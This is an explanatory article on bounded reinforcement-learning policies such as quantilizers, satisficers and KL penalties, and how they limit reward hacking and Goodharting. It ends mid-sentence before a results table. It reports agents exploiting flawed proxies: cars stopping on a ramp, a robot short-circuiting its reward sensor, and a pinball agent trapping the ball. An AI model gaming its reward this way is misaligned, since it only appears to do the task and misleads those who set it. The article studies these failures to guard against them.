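# Satisficing, quantilizing and other bounded policies in reinforcement learning: what the experiments show

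## What is a bounded policy, and how is its success measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what it did. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action a in each state s. The return is the total of the rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

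Standard reinforcement learning sets no level of return that counts as high enough. A bounded policy is designed to stop short of the maximum. Designers might want this because the reward function they write seldom captures exactly what they care about.

A traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows the problem. A learned policy drove some of the cars on a highway and its on-ramp, and a model of human driving drove the rest. The aim was short commutes, but the reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose, even though the commutes of those stuck on the ramp grew without limit.

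Here the proxy reward, the imperfect reward on which the agent trains, is average speed. The true reward, which measures what the designers want and which the agent does not see in training, is negative commute time. Speed was a reasonable choice because, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies*, higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers. The paper defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. A base policy is some trusted starting behavior, such as typical human driving. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the correlation carries almost no information about what happens when a car does. Under this definition, an agent that trains on the exact negative of the true reward will do terribly but has not exploited a proxy, because its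 reward correlates negatively with the true reward.

### The Goodhart curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) make this more exact in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. As the proxy is optimized further, the proxy return keeps rising, but the true return rises only up to a critical point and then falls. This fall is called Goodharting, or overoptimization. They compare it to a student who can raise an exam score by learning the subject but also, given enough incentive, by cheating.

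The "amount of optimization" can mean the number of training steps, the size of the network, the number of samples a system chooses from, or how far the policy has moved from where it began.

Karwowski and colleagues found this fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards and produced 30,400 data points in all. The fall is therefore common, at least in toy settings, but far from inevitable. For a broad class of methods that select among samples, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the true-reward curve changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives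 the simplest case of harmless error. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting harder on it does no damage.

Goodharting is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which usually means earning high proxy reward through behavior the designers did not want. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition that an experimenter can check, under which a policy optimized for the proxy is reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 40, training raises it to 65, and more training lowers it to 50. That is Goodharting but not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the return is still above 40. If it had fallen to 20, it would be both. If the return fell from 40 without ever rising, that would be reward hacking but not Goodharting as Karwowski and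 colleagues define it, because their definition includes the early improvement.

Some exploits do not lower performance on the real task. Wahi reports a production system in which an AI judge graded a language model's reasoning. An automated revision of the model's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied vocabulary that the judge tended to reward. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

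### Ways of holding back

If true reward peaks and then falls, the obvious response is to optimize less, and some theory supports this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will end in catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that, however little information designers can convey, some proxy exists with which a sufficiently constrained agent beats the starting level. Designers would still have to find that proxy and the right constraint.

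The main ways of holding back are these:

- A quantilizer, in the scheme of Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, say the top 10%.
- A satisficer aims for a set level of reward, the aspiration level, and does not try to exceed it.
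- A reward cap cuts off the proxy reward at a ceiling, so that behavior scoring above the ceiling earns nothing extra.
- A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the base policy.
- Early stopping ends training before the agent has fully optimized the proxy.
- Less greedy selection softens best-of-n, in which a system draws n samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, by choosing among the n at random with odds that favor high scores.

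The standing objection to all of them is that they sacrifice performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classes satisficers and quantilizers as limited optimization and predicts that they will not be cost-effective, because they restrict useful and harmful planning alike. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping cannot distinguish a policy that earned its reward from one that hacked it, so they limit the gain from both. A bound can also be too loose or too tight. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) describes both errors in robot control, where selecting samples too sharply makes the robot follow overestimated scores and selecting too softly makes it ignore useful information in them.

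### Measuring distance with KL divergence

A penalty on moving away from the base policy requires a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ in a given state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat.

A car on the ramp can merge or wait. Under the base policy it merges with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. If the new policy does each half the time, its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. If the new policy always waits, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. If the policy is unchanged, the divergence is zero. If the base policy never waited, any policy that sometimes waits would have infinite divergence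 from it. Swapping the two policies in the half-and-half case gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order in which the policies are compared.

In the training of language models, where an "action" is a whole response to a prompt, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard penalized objective as

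$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{proxy reward}\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The coefficient β is the reward penalty for each nat of distance. With β = 0.1, the car that always waits has a penalty of 0.23 for its 2.30 nats, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the proxy reward by more than 0.23. With β = 1, the gain would have to exceed 2.30.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence of best-of-n from the base policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Wahi gives as an upper bound. By this formula, the best of 10 samples is about 1.4 nats from the base policy and the best of 1,000 is about 5.9, so a divergence of a few nats can reflect a lot of selection.

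KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not how much harm the change does. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward and still have a large divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little divergence. The ramp example illustrates the second case. Drivers there sometimes wait, so a policy can move all the way to the exploit with a divergence of 2.30 nats per decision. Adopting a bad action produces more divergence the rarer that action is under the base policy, so a KL penalty protects best against behavior that the base policy almost never shows.

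### Three yardsticks

A bounded policy has two jobs, to prevent a loss and to leave a useful gain, and no single number covers both.

The first yardstick is the drop from peak true reward. Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then measure how much true return disappears between the peak of the curve and full optimization. They call this the normalised drop height. Second comes the comparison with the base policy: final true return minus the base policy's true return. A negative result is reward hacking in the strict sense. The third yardstick is the share of the available gain that the method keeps,

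$$\text{share kept} = \frac{J(\text{method}) - J(\text{base})}{J(\text{trained on true reward}) - J(\text{base})},$$

where J is the expected true return. A method that does as well as training on the true reward itself scores 100%, and one that merely matches the base policy scores zero.

A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 40 and a policy trained on the true reward has a true return of 90, so the available gain is 50 points.

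| Policy trained on the proxy | Peak | Final | Drop | Against base | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 65 | 20 | 45 | −20 | −40% |
| Loose bound | 65 | 50 | 15 | +10 | 20% |
| Tight bound | 45 | 45 | 0 | +5 | 10% |
| Stopped exactly at the peak | 65 | 65 | 0 | +25 | 50% |

The tight bound scores perfectly on the first measure and passes the second, but it misses nine tenths of the available gain. The loose bound allows Goodharting but still delivers twice as much gain as the tight one. "No Goodharting" is a weak claim on its own, because the unmodified base policy never has a drop either.

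In the last row, even perfect stopping recovers only half the gain, because no point on this curve reaches the other half. That loss comes from the proxy, so one should check the unbounded run's peak before attributing a low share to a bound.

The ceiling in the third yardstick comes from a training run, which may fall short of the best possible policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to serve as this ceiling in each of their simulators. In one of them, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, some policies trained on the proxy with a penalty for leaving the states the base policy usually visits scored above that ceiling. A share above 100% is therefore possible, and means only that the reference run was not very good.

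### Where the true reward comes from

All three measures require scoring policies by the true reward, which is unavailable in real applications, since designers who could compute it would train on it. Experimenters therefore build settings in which they know the true reward and hide it from the agent. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxy and evaluated them on the true reward, as most later work does.

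In a simulator, both the true reward and the proxy can be formulas. Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulated pandemic, where the proxy leaves out the political damage from restrictions, and a simulated diabetes patient, where the true reward tracks the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. These tests are clean, but the experimenters chose the flaw in each proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned their training settings largely to ensure that unrestrained policies would hack the reward. Such experiments can show whether a bound works against a severe exploit, but not how often severe exploits occur.

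No formula exists for a good answer to an open-ended question, and collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore use a large reward model, the gold reward model, in place of human judges. It labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the experimenters track the gold score as the policy optimizes the proxy. Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. When a task has an answer key, experimenters can use the key to measure the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) counts correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the count again rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more samples.

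A gold reward model is the true reward only because the experimenters define it that way. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could hack their gold model too, so they did not train a language model directly on it to get a ceiling. Without that ceiling, their language-model results can be judged only against the base policy and the unbounded run. Wahi advises treating true reward as an idealization and stating what the independent evaluation actually measures, whether that is performance on a test suite, an expert's opinion or a bigger model's score.

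## How does a quantilizer limit the harm from a wrong reward?

Jessica Taylor introduced the method in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it for a finite list of actions. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, then goes down the list from the top, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches a chosen fraction q. If the last action's probability would take the total past q, only the part that fits is kept. The quantilizer drops every action below that point and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to 1.

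In this invented example, a hospital wants a program to shorten its waiting list for surgery. The base policy is what human managers usually do, and the proxy reward is the number of names that leave the list. The last three columns give each action's probability under quantilizers with different values of q.

| Action | Base probability | Names removed | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
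| Delete old entries without calling anyone | 0.01 | 900 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Pay a private clinic | 0.04 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Operate on weekends | 0.05 | 350 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Operate in the evenings | 0.10 | 300 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Send patients to another hospital | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill canceled slots by phone | 0.15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorder the operating schedule | 0.15 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
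| Send appointment reminders | 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire a temporary nurse | 0.10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.25, the top four actions have a combined base probability of 0.20. The fifth has a base probability of 0.10, but only 0.05 of that falls within the top 0.25, so its final probability is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q shrinks, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes. In this example, that happens at q = 0.01.

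Suppose the proxy is right about nine of the actions and badly wrong about the first, deleting entries. This takes 900 names off the list, but people lose their operations, so the true reward is −2,000. The proxy overstates the reward by 2,900, which is the action's hidden cost.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 175 | 29 | 146 |
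| 0.25 | 340 | 116 | 224 |
| 0.1 | 425 | 290 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 2,900 | −2,000 |

A quantilizer's true reward rises and then falls as q shrinks, so quantilizers can also Goodhart. The 0.1-quantilizer earns less true reward than the base policy, which meets the strict definition of reward hacking, even though it picks a sensible action nine times out of ten.

### The 1/q bound

The hidden cost in the table grows by a factor of 4, then 10, then 100, which is 1/q each time. That is the fastest it can grow. The recipe either drops an action or divides its base probability by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Write π₀ for the base policy, Q for the quantilizer and c(a) for the hidden cost of action a. Then

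$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The middle step requires c(a) to be zero or more for every action, which is an important assumption. The argument uses no other property of c. The designers need to know only that the base policy seldom takes the dangerous action, not which action that is.

If the base policy causes some disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 10. At q = 0.001, the disaster could happen every time. The actual rate can be lower, and it is zero if the disaster ranks too low on the proxy to be selected. But the bound only limits how much the base policy's rate can multiply, and a tenfold increase that is tolerable for a small billing error may not be for a catastrophe.

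The cap applies to every action separately, which makes it stricter than a limit on KL divergence. KL divergence averages over actions, so a policy can stay within the limit while making a single action much more likely. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats could cause the 1-in-1,000 disaster about 43% of the time if it kept all the other actions in their old proportions.

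According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers are also optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way. To see why, suppose a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. If only that action carried a hidden cost, the policy's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base level. To stay within that limit for every possible cost function, a policy must therefore cap each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. The policy that gets the most proxy reward under these caps is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to one.

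The bound also addresses an old worry about satisficers, that an agent content with "good enough" might still build a maximizer because a maximizer would surely reach the target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base policy would very rarely hand decisions to a maximizer. This protection comes entirely from the base policy, so a base policy that delegates freely would provide none.

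### Drawing samples

Real problems rarely have a short list of actions with known probabilities. If we can sample from the base policy, we can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions, scoring them with the proxy, and picking one at random from the best qN. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.1, we would pick from the best 100.

The 1/q cap survives this approximation intact. An action with base probability p turns up Np times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final pick, so the action's overall probability is at most p/q. A small sample therefore costs some proxy reward and leaves the safety bound alone. (Best-of-n is the extreme case that keeps one sample, and its cap is n.)

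Sampling takes more computation as q gets smaller. At q = 0.000001, each decision takes at least a million draws, and each draw has to be evaluated. If good actions are that rare under the base policy, one would rather search for them directly, but an ordinary search lacks the quantilizer's cap on expected harm.

The position is worse when the base policy is a person, because only recorded demonstrations are available. Carey keeps the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward and trains a neural network to imitate them. Carey notes that this departs from the theory in two ways, since the demonstrations are only a sample of what the person might do, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. The second departure is a concern for imitation methods in general, because a network may occasionally do something that no demonstrator would. If hidden costs have no upper limit, a policy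 that gives any probability to such an action has no guaranteed level of true reward.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

So far the proxy has only overrated actions. Real proxies also underrate them, so Carey models the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be negative or positive. The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base policy. In the hospital example, k is 29. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. Carey asks which strategy has the best worst case over all hidden rewards that fit these conditions.

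Quantilizing wins if the proxy can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them by at most some amount c. The guarantee is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{proxy reward}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With c = 0 the last term is zero, and for the hospital at q = 0.25 the formula gives 340 − 116 = 224, matching the table. The last term is needed because a decent average can conceal large losses offset by large gains, and a quantilizer might drop the actions with the hidden gains and keep the ones with the losses. If the proxy can underrate an action by even 26 names, the 0.25-quantilizer's guarantee falls to 146, which is what the hospital gets by imitating its managers. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper identifies the same weakness: quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

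Even with c = 0, lowering q is worthwhile only if the proxy reward of the top actions rises faster than the allowance k/q. If all actions score about the same, departing from the base policy adds risk without benefit.

Quantilizing is no longer the best choice if the errors are reversed, so that the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them by at most c. Pure optimization then has a guaranteed minimum, because the top-ranked action is worth at least its proxy reward minus c. If c were 500 in the hospital example, the maximizer would be guaranteed 900 − 500 = 400, compared with 146 for imitation. The 0.1-quantilizer would be guaranteed only 425 − 500 = −75. Its worst case occurs when every action it takes is overrated by the full 500 and some action it dropped has a hidden benefit large enough to make the demonstrations look adequate anyway.

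If hidden losses and gains both have no limit, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. Any other policy must take some action more often than the base policy does and another less often. If the first action carries a large hidden loss and the second a large hidden gain, sized so that they cancel on average under the base policy, the demonstrations look fine but the other policy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

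| What the proxy can get wrong | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates without limit, underrates by at most c | A quantilizer | Its proxy reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Underrates without limit, overrates by at most c | Optimization or imitation, whichever gives more | Highest proxy reward − c, or base proxy reward − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | Base proxy reward − k |

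A narrow task can fit the top row. In one of Carey's test problems, a pinball game, the proxy is the game's score and the only hidden term is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, so the proxy reward is never lower than the true reward. An open-ended task, where an action may have large, unforeseen effects, both good and bad, looks much more like the bottom row. Both rows describe worst cases, in which an opponent chooses the hidden reward. Carey's quantilizers beat proxy maximizers on two tasks where no guarantee applied.

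The same theorems show that some obvious alternatives to a quantilizer can fail to limit the harm. Many algorithms maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to the demonstrations. Carey observes that when the actions form a continuum, such a method may settle on one exact action. That action has a base probability of zero, so the potential loss is unlimited.

### Quantilizing when the reward signal is corrupt

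Sometimes there is no trusted base policy to sample from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adapts quantilization to an agent that has only its own reward signal, which is false in some states. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so a maximizer would stay there.

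The quantilizing agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one of the states where the observed reward was at least some threshold δ, each with equal odds, goes there and stays. If the shower is one of many such states, the agent probably ends up in a different one.

Everitt and colleagues measure the result by regret, the gap in true reward per step between the agent and an ideal agent that knows where the corruption is. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so regret does too. With a well-chosen δ, the long-run regret is at most

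$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

Here q is the number of corrupt states, not the quantilizer's fraction, and |S| is the number of states. In a world of 1,000 states with one corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. At least about 32 states meet it. In the worst case, one of them is the corrupt state and has a true reward of 0, so the agent has about a 3% chance of picking it. The agent loses about another 3% because the uncorrupted states may be worth only 0.968, which brings the regret to about 0.06. A lower threshold would reduce the chance of picking the corrupt state but admit states with lower rewards, and the square root balances the two losses.

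The bound weakens fast as corruption spreads. With 1% of states corrupt it is 0.19, and with 10% it is 0.53. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The number of corrupt states has a known upper limit.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so exploration never traps it.
- Every state has an action that lets the agent stay there.
- High true rewards are common. At least half the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

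The authors concede that agents can rarely stay wherever they like outside toy problems. The quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption, which provides so many uncorrupted high-reward states that a random choice among the high-reward states is unlikely to land on the corrupt one. Under the same assumptions, a maximizer's worst-case regret is still close to 1. The assumptions also don't protect a more sophisticated agent that treats the reward signal only as evidence about the true reward, because it can't tell a corrupt state from an excellent one.

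Randomness helps here because corrupt states tend to have high readings. If corruption were unrelated to the readings, picking at random would gain nothing. The benefit also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice between an honest state with a reward just under 1 and a corrupt state with a reading of exactly 1. One action leads to the honest state, and a great many lead to the corrupt one. Agents that add randomness to their actions nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks at random between the two states reaches the honest one half the time.

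In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets and never finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues guess that a quantilizer could give up about that much observed reward and then choose from a large pool of honest options, the many ways of winning. They call this speculation and did not test it.

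### Single actions and whole policies

The 1/q bound applies to a single decision, so it doesn't limit the harm from a series of decisions. MIRI's summary mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, each with base probability 1 in 100, so that the base policy causes it once in 10,000 attempts. If the agent quantilizes each decision at q = 0.1, the probability of each action can rise to 1 in 10 and the probability of the disaster to 1 in 100, a hundredfold increase. Over T decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)^T.

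The problem can be extreme even when each step looks harmless. For example, a trading program's base policy might buy or sell one share every minute on a coin flip, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as software. Some sequence of trades encodes a malicious program. A policy that produces that sequence only doubles the probability of each action it takes, from 0.5 to 1, so it respects the cap for q = 0.5 at every step.

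If decisions are independent and their costs add up, quantilizing each one keeps the total expected cost within 1/q times that of the base policy. Decisions in reinforcement learning usually aren't independent, because each action affects the next state. For example, a robot ten steps from a ledge, whose base policy steps toward it with probability 0.1 each time, walks straight off once in ten billion tries on average, but it could do so every time if each step is quantilized at q = 0.1.

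The alternative is to quantilize once, treating an entire policy or episode as one action. Carey's analysis does this for multi-step tasks, and the original bound then holds for the whole episode. But all the steps share one limit on how much their combined probability can increase. If a tenfold increase is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step becomes only about 2.3% more likely than under the base policy. The agent can therefore improve on the base policy in a few places or very slightly everywhere.

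Without a base policy, sampling at random among high-reward policies can fail to help because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, many of them may reach the same corrupt state by different routes. Their general agent therefore assigns each candidate policy its own set of states from which it earns reward, with no overlap between sets, and favors policies that earn reward from many states. The agent would have to evaluate every fixed policy in the environment, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. Its regret bound is also weak, because an agent that spends most of its time traveling earns little in any one state.

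A more tractable version exists for finite Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completes a method that limits how often the agent visits each state. Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the same for the base policy. If each state has an unknown penalty, and these penalties average at most η under the base policy, then the quantilal policy solves

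$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy reward}] - \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z(s)}{Z_0(s)}.$$

The second term is the worst expected penalty the policy could incur, reached when the whole penalty sits on the state whose visits have increased by the largest ratio. For the robot near the ledge, that ratio would run into the billions, so no ordinary reward would justify the walk. Simply taking the top fraction does not work here, because an agent cannot visit states in whatever proportions it likes.

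With the usual discounting, a quantilal policy can depend only on the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy can, though it may have to choose actions at random. Kosoy had already shown how to approximate one in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem, and the 2018 result extends this to an exact solution. In that sense, quantilizing is no harder than ordinary planning. The method requires a full model of the environment, and the penalties must belong to single states and add up over time. The trading program breaks the second condition because no individual trade does any harm. Including the entire trading record in the state would fix this, but after a million trades there would be 2^1,000,000 possible records to plan over.

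## Did quantilizers avoid reward hacking in experiments?

Researchers appear to have tested quantilizers against a deliberately flawed reward in only two published studies, both small. Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles in 2017, and Carey used three simple games in 2019. In nearly every comparison, quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximized the flawed reward. Carey also compared quantilizers with plain imitation of the demonstrators, which they clearly beat in only one game, at one setting.

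### One corrupt tile

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizer for corrupt reward signals on a grid of tiles. The quantilizer settles on a random tile among those with an observed reward of at least δ. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 per step and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The task never reset, so an agent that settled on the corrupt tile could stay there for the rest of the run.

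They compared it with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The ordinary version took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The softmax version always chose at random, with odds that favored higher estimates. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

The table shows average true reward per step. For the quantilizers, the figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs, which was tiny for the other two agents. The last two rows are calculations, explained below.

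| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Predicted for any of these δ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
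| Any tile at random | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Observed reward exceeds true reward by 1 on the corrupt tile and equals it everywhere else, so the gap between an agent's average observed and true rewards is the share of time it spent on that tile. This was about 90% for Q-learning and between 55% and 64% for the softmax version, but the extra randomness helped little. In the one-goal grid, the softmax agent averaged about 0.1 per step when it was off the corrupt tile, which is the reward an empty tile gives.

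The bottom row of the table gives the expected true reward of an agent that picks one of the 25 tiles at random and stays there. If we treat this agent's policy as the base policy, both kinds of Q-learning were reward hacking in the strict sense in all three grids.

All three values of δ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt tile. With g goals, the quantilizer should pick a goal with probability g/(g + 1) and average 0.9g/(g + 1). The six averages for two and four goals are all within about two standard errors of this prediction, where the standard error over 100 runs is about 0.03 to 0.045. The differences between thresholds in those grids are probably noise.

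With four goals, the quantilizers kept 65% to 80% of the possible gain from choosing a tile at random to the maximum of 0.9. With two goals, they kept 46% to 62%.

These averages combine two very different outcomes, which is why the standard deviations are so large. The quantilizer picks a tile only once, so with four goals about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile for good, while the others earn 0.9 per step. Someone who deploys a single robot would get one of these outcomes, not the average. A robot that picked a new tile every day would get closer to the average over time, but it would spend about a fifth of its days on the corrupt tile.

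### The one-goal shortfall

With one goal, the quantilizer should end up on the corrupt tile half the time, whatever its threshold, but it spent 46% of its time there at δ = 0.2, 81% at δ = 0.5 and 93% at δ = 0.8. The last two figures are much too far from 50% to be chance. At δ = 0.8, the value the paper's theory recommends for 25 tiles, the quantilizer earned 0.049, less than an agent would get by picking a tile at random, so taken at face value it was reward hacking.

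The same runs had a second oddity. Away from the corrupt tile, the one-goal quantilizers averaged 0.70 per step at all three thresholds. An agent that stayed on the goal would earn 0.90, which is what the quantilizers averaged away from the corrupt tile in the other two grids.

The one-goal results don't match the agent and grid that the paper describes. I think a bug or an unreported difference in settings is a much more likely explanation than a real weakness in quantilizing, because under the definition δ can't matter here.

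The paper notes only that the best δ varies with the number of goals. The shorter conference version by Everitt and colleagues includes only the four-goal results and describes the different thresholds as giving similar results, which is true of that grid. It omits the results in which a quantilizer did badly.

Even the good results depend on the ratio of goal tiles to corrupt tiles, which the experimenters chose. With one goal and four corrupt tiles, the same formula predicts a true reward of 0.18. The theoretical regret bound does not cover these grids, because it assumes that high true rewards are common, and at most four of the 25 tiles had one. The two- and four-goal runs confirm the basic arithmetic that a random choice among high-scoring options works well if most of them have high true rewards.

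An agent that could identify the corrupt tiles would not need to rely on chance. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually from tile to tile, so a tile whose reward differs too sharply from the others must be corrupt. The agent replaces that tile's reward with a cautious estimate based on the trustworthy tiles. In each of two 25-tile grids, an ordinary agent earned a true reward of 48 when trained on the corrupt reward and 64 when trained on the true reward. The detecting agent also earned 64, but needed about twice as many training episodes.

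Mancuso and colleagues did not run a quantilizer for comparison. Their method recovered the entire loss, which a random choice that includes corrupt tiles can't be expected to do. However, the designers had to supply a measure of distance under which the true reward was smooth, which a quantilizer does not require.

### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey's experiments are closer to quantilizing as Taylor proposed it, because they have a base policy (human play). Carey took three standard test problems and changed the reward the agent receives.

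| Game | True reward | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −1 per step until the car reaches the finish line | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Duration of the episode plus distance traveled | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
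| Video Pinball | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's proxy is more reasonable than it looks, since human players who leaned the robot forward tended to perform better. The pinball penalty is a free parameter that reflects how much the designer dislikes the bumper trick, so a large enough penalty will make any agent that relies on the trick look bad.

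Carey played the Mountain Car episodes by hand. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper episodes in about four hours, and the pinball episodes came from a public collection of human Atari play. (The paper credits 1,462 Hopper episodes to Carey and 2,273 to the student, which makes 3,735, not 3,835.)

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to predict the person's action in each situation (behavioral cloning), using only the fraction q of episodes with the highest proxy reward. The imitator was the same network trained on all the episodes. The maximizer was a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy reward. For Mountain Car, Carey picked an algorithm that could learn the task well when given the true reward, so the maximizer's failure there was due to the proxy and not an inability to learn.

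The maximizer earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward each time. Against the imitator, the results were weaker:

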